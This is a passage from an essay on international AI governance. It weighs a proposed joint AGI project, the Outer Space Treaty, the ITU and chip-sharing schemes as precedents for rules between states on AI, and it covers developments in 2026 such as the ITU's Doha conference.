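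The deadline might also come too late. Under the 2026 proposal, a system is AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. A system that had automated AI research but could not yet do most physical work would not qualify, so the five years would not have started, even though the project might already have an overwhelming lead.

Forethought defends interim terms by arguing that people would design better permanent institutions after more thought and with AGI's help. That is a good reason to avoid permanent rules now, but it does not give the strongest member a reason to accept new ones later. The treaty would need a default that the United States had more reason to avoid, such as a drop in its share of the votes to 40% on a fixed date unless members agreed otherwise. The other founders would still have to enforce the change, and their kill switches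 might not work against a government with much more advanced AI.

MacAskill and Hadshar want voting shares to be fixed because a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Intelsat's later rule, which tied votes to use, would have a similar weakness if one country used far more AI than the others. But fixed shares would preserve the American majority even if the reasons for it disappeared. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

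### Prospects in late 2026

Some governments have begun to form a coalition without the United States, but it differs from the one MacAskill had in mind. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that the leaders of Canada, France, Norway and Finland were discussing global controls on AI. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president suggested a worldwide supervisory regime, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set limits. Of the four countries, only Canada is on MacAskill's list of founders. The leaders want rules for AI developers, whereas his coalition would bargain for a share in developing AGI.

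*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) makes an even more modest request. It urges Canada and the European Union to use a summit in Montreal to demand more information about companies' most capable models, which the companies often do not release. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use AI in science and give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The 16 included Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, all of which would be founders in MacAskill's design. Such cooperation can benefit allies without giving them any control over the leading models.

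The full design is therefore not feasible under present conditions. The United States would have to limit its freedom of action, the leading companies would have to give up independent control of their most important work, and the other founders might have to find well over $100 billion. MacAskill presents it mainly as a plan to have ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion, which is a sensible use for it. American officials had no plan for an international organisation when Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, but they were able to spend two years negotiating one. Governments that wait until AGI is close may have much less time to negotiate.

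## The Outer Space Treaty and the ITU as precedents for AI

Governments could also limit AI without jointly owning any of it. They would have to agree on rules for their own companies and keep those rules up to date. The Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for agreeing on limits early, and the ITU for revising technical rules over many decades.

### What each superpower gave up

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific. The radiation damaged several satellites, including Telstar, which NASA launched the next day. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still station them in orbit.

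Neither superpower had much reason to put nuclear weapons in orbit. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, costs more than a missile in a silo and is harder to maintain. In September 1962 the American deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered an agreement to keep them out, and Kennedy welcomed the offer the next day. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states not to station such weapons in space, but its resolution made no provision for inspection.

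Other principles took more bargaining. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and ban spy satellites, but the United States had just chartered Comsat, a private satellite company, and used spy satellites to count Soviet missiles. By late 1963 the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own and dropped its demand to ban them. It also accepted private companies, provided that a government authorised and supervised them. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that December.

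The two countries turned to a binding treaty in 1966, the year both landed unmanned probes on the Moon. President Johnson proposed one in May, both governments submitted drafts in June, and the Assembly endorsed the final text in December. The table includes the two issues they had settled in 1963.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
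| Private companies | Free to operate | Excluded | Allowed under state supervision |
| Spy satellites | Legal | Illegal | No rule |
| Visits to another state's Moon base | At any time | By agreement, if reciprocal | Reciprocal, with advance notice |
| Reports on missions | Compulsory | Voluntary | As far as "feasible and practicable" |
| Tracking stations abroad | Host country decides | Equal access for all if the host admits anyone | Host considers requests equally, but must agree to terms |

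The Soviet Union made concessions on companies, spy satellites and tracking stations, and the United States accepted a wider treaty with weaker rules on inspection and reporting. Neither country gave up a weapon, satellite or rocket it already had.

Agreement was easier because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew which of them would put people on the Moon first. Each could accept a ban on territorial claims as protection against losing the race, knowing it would give up little if it won. After a landing, the winner would have had more to lose by giving up its claim. The US Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty by 88 votes to 0 in April 1967.

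The negotiators left several important questions open. They did not define where outer space begins or what "peaceful purposes" means. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, and they did not restrict missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. They also did not decide whether a company that mines the Moon owns what it extracts.

In November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. He judged that this did not breach the treaty. In 2024, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. There is still no public evidence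 that any state has stationed one there.

The same UN committee tried to settle the mining question in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than 20 states belong to it, and none of them has sent people into space on its own rockets. Countries with space programmes had been willing to give up claims to the Moon, but they would not accept a duty to share what they might earn there.

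### Harding's case for the treaty

Verity Harding, then at the AI company DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, saw the Outer Space Treaty as a reason for optimism about AI. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) responded to people in the field who doubted that governments could agree even on general principles. Harding points out that spaceflight in the 1960s resembled AI in the potential size of the advance, the uncertainty about when and how it would come, and the tension between the leading powers. She argues that if the superpowers could agree during the Cold War, in a world at least as dangerous as today's, rivals should be able to agree on AI.

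Harding also defends the treaty's brevity. The negotiators did not wait until they could foresee every problem, so the world had a basic legal framework by the time astronauts reached the Moon. Harding attributes much of this success to political leadership, such as Kennedy's commitment to a Moon landing. The essay also objects to treating AI as an arms race between the United States and China, because this neglects what Britain, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan and African countries could do. In the 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Harding discussed the space treaty alongside British rules on embryo research and the early management of the internet.

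Harding concedes that the treaty will probably not last as a framework. The treaty has no answer to space debris or to plans for military space forces. Harding also thinks its drafters did not expect that private organisations would ever be able to afford space exploration.

That last point is only partly right. Nobody in 1967 planned for a company with thousands of satellites, but the negotiators had argued about private companies since 1962, and Comsat was already selling satellite service when they finished. They made governments responsible for companies because they expected companies to be involved. The treaty therefore does offer a precedent for regulating an industry through the states that license it, which helps Harding's case. The precedent is limited, though, because the drafters did not say what supervision a government must provide, and each government decides for itself.

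### Limits on an empty place

A tougher objection to Harding's argument is that the treaty restrained states mainly where they were not yet active. Quartz, reporting on the essay, contrasted the treaty's firm wording with the vague AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Its example of firm wording was the ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies, but no state had a base on the Moon at the time. The treaty is less strict about orbit, where both superpowers already had military satellites, and bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there.

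AI, by contrast, is already in wide use. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms were everywhere and that businesses increasingly used them to automate their work. A limit on AI would therefore immediately impose costs on companies and customers. In 2018 Canada and France led an effort, backed by the G7 group of rich democracies, to create a regulatory body for AI, but the United States blocked it on the grounds that it would hold back American innovation.

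Governments can still renounce some possible uses of AI without giving up much they want, as they could with the Moon in 1967. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted to hand over that decision, so the promise required little of them, much like the earlier promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Such promises can reassure each side about the other and make a later change of policy more embarrassing. But they are weak evidence that the same governments would stop training more powerful models, because both want those models.

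Khan also objected that any rules written now would probably be wrong or soon out of date. Governments would therefore need a body that could adjust the rules, and the Outer Space Treaty does not provide one. Harding's example of embryo research meets this need better. Britain's first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978, a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and Parliament created a licensing authority in 1990. Britain was regulating an existing practice, and the authority could change its licence conditions without a new law. But Britain did not need the consent of a rival power.

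### What AI could borrow from the ITU

The ITU has a process for making rules, which the Outer Space Treaty lacks. Nearly every state belongs to the ITU, its members revise the Radio Regulations every three or four years, and each government licenses its own companies under the agreed rules. Even so, the ITU has attracted less interest as a model for AI than the UN agencies for nuclear energy and aviation.

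The closest detailed proposal is a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues on the international governance of civilian AI. They proposed an organisation that would set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulator enforced them, and certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it advanced chips. They took their models mainly from aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

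Their plan divides work between an international body and national regulators, as the ITU does, and adds the sanctions that the ITU lacks. Satellite operators can file through whichever government suits them, and certification would also discourage AI companies from similarly moving to countries with lax rules. The weakness is that members would have to cut off trade with a country even when its AI was cheap and useful.

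The ITU's timetable would be too slow for some AI rules. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls 64-fold in four years. A limit on the size of training runs, like the one in MacAskill's draft treaty, would therefore be far too high by the next conference.

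Members could avoid this by setting the principle in a treaty and leaving the number to a technical committee. The International Maritime Organization uses a related method for safety rules, in which a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. Inmarsat's members had no such procedure, and one set of their amendments took eight years to come into force.

The reason states obey matters more than speed. The ITU has few sanctions, but operators follow its rules because interference harms both sides. AI developers have a similar incentive where their systems have to work together. If AI agents from different countries are to exchange payments or verify each other's identity, every developer gains from a common standard and loses customers by ignoring it. Safety rules are different because a company that skips an expensive test may release its product sooner,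 while other people bear much of the risk. An AI body with the ITU's powers could therefore do well on technical standards but badly on safety.

ITU members have found it harder to agree when they move beyond shared technical problems. At the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai, they tried to update a separate treaty on international telecommunications. Some governments wanted provisions touching on the internet, which others saw as a step toward state control. Eighty-nine countries signed the revised treaty, but 55, including the United States and Britain, did not. Most of the same countries still agreed on radio frequencies at other ITU conferences.

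### What the ITU decided on AI in November 2026

The ITU already works on AI. In September 2022 the United States and Canada submitted a joint draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs*, to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, the ITU's highest body. European governments submitted their own draft, and members combined the two into Resolution 214. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the ITU's AI work under three headings: practical solutions and knowledge; skills; and standards and policy.

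By 2026 the American position had changed. In September President Trump announced that the United States would call AI "super intelligence" and rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The United States then proposed rewriting Resolution 214 at the ITU's next plenipotentiary conference, in Doha. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article, reports that the proposal would have adopted the new name, removed references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The article describes the five other proposals, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam, as modest.

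The conference ended on 27 November. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, lists what members agreed on AI:

- They will promote its secure and interoperable use.
- They will support international AI standards and good practice for more efficient and resilient communications.
- They will help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it.

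These are instructions for the ITU's work over the next four years and do not limit what anyone may build. The announced priorities refer to AI, not super intelligence, but they also include nothing on AI regulation or ethics, so it is unclear how much of the American proposal survived. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the final documents, but that the ITU had restricted the provisional text to authorised users.

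Rival governments continued to serve together on the ITU's elected bodies. The United States and China both won seats on its 48-member Council, which controls the budget, and on the 12-member board that interprets the radio rules. Russia won a seat on neither. Alexander argues in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that open battles over the internet are fading and that the ITU can concentrate on connecting the 26% of people still offline. Alexander, a former American official who managed the end of US oversight of the internet's naming system, may be too hopeful, because CircleID reported that governments arrived in Doha with competing proposals on internet addresses, network security and the treaty that had divided them in 2012.

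The broader UN debate on AI takes place elsewhere. An independent scientific panel presented its first report at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to IISD, the panel warned that present safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel supplies evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can make binding rules, as the ITU can.

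### Dividing computing power

No major proposal would divide the world's computing power among countries the way ITU members divided orbits. The closest equivalents would share money or access. In 2024, a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. MacAskill's design for a joint AGI project would give part of its equity to countries outside the project.

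In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that set national quotas for AI chips. Most countries could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Unlike orbital allotments, these quotas were ceilings imposed by an exporting country, and they reserved no chips for anyone.

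A true counterpart to the ITU's plan would be expensive. If manufacturers made 10 million AI chips a year and governments reserved a tenth of them for equal division among the ITU's 194 members, each country would get about 5,155 chips. Tonga would have one for every 20 people, and Nigeria one for every 45,000. Governments could divide the chips by population instead, but at $30,000 each, the reserved chips would still cost $30 billion a year.

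An orbital position costs nothing to produce, and the ITU's plan took little from anyone because the reserved bands were almost unused. Chips, by contrast, already have owners, and the companies that buy them want more than they can get. A reserved chip would be useful sooner than a reserved orbital position, though, because a country could rent it out through a data centre abroad. Equity in a project that does not exist yet is a better parallel to the unused bands, because nobody has to give anything up to create it.

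### When a comparison helps

In a 1997 article, the political scientist M. J. Peterson traced how space law itself grew out of comparisons with places governments already had rules for. If space was like the air above a country, a satellite would need permission from every state it crossed, but if space was like the high seas, the satellite could pass freely. Peterson argued that such analogies narrowed the range of solutions governments considered.

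National interests helped decide which comparison countries adopted. Sputnik crossed many countries in 1957 without permission, and none of them formally protested. This suited American officials, who were planning spy satellites. For the Moon, the negotiators had a more recent model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned military bases and established a right of inspection. The equatorial states' 1976 claim was in effect an attempt to return to the rules for airspace, long after the countries with satellites had settled on different rules.

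A comparison can also hide a policy choice by favouring one side in a dispute that the original rules never addressed. When the FCC called a satellite a "cable in the sky", ownership by the cable companies seemed natural. Similarly, people who compare space with the high seas sometimes add that a fisherman owns the catch without owning the sea, which makes private mining on the Moon seem natural.

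The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has the same difficulty. Inspectors can account for nuclear material because a bomb needs several kilograms of it and it is hard to produce. They could count advanced chips in a similar way, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it almost instantly. In a 2024 report for RAND, Michael Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He treated nuclear-style controls as suitable if dangerous AI turns out to need scarce physical resources. Evidence about the cost of training can show whether it does, so this question is more useful than whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons.

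Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp also drew conditional lessons from history in a 2020 paper on whether AI needs a central international body. They found that such a body could be more efficient and have more political influence than many small ones. It could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might discourage states from joining. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, and that for the time being governments should watch whether the existing separate institutions organised themselves. The history of space treaties supports their worry about participation, since the Outer Space Treaty has over 100 parties, far more than the stricter Moon Agreement.

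Taken together, this research and the satellite cases suggest a short test. A precedent is a good guide to designing rules for AI to the extent that:

- the states whose cooperation matters would have the same reason to comply;
- other states could detect a breach in time to respond;
- the governments that sign could control the companies that do the work;
- the comparison also explains the cases in which the original approach failed.

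The table applies the first condition, because it separates the cases most clearly.

| Satellite rule | Why states accepted it | AI rule they might accept for the same reason | AI rule it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | Neither superpower wanted them there | Human control of nuclear launches | A halt to training larger models |
| Coordination of frequencies | Interference harms both sides | Common standards for AI agents | Costly safety tests |
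| Reserved orbital shares | The bands were almost unused | Shares in a future joint project | Redistribution of existing chips |

The other conditions cast doubt on even some of the entries in the third column. Governments can track satellites from the ground, and an operator notices interference as soon as it begins. But nobody outside a military command can easily see how much its officers rely on AI when they advise a president on a nuclear launch. A promise to keep people in control would therefore depend more on trust than the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit does.
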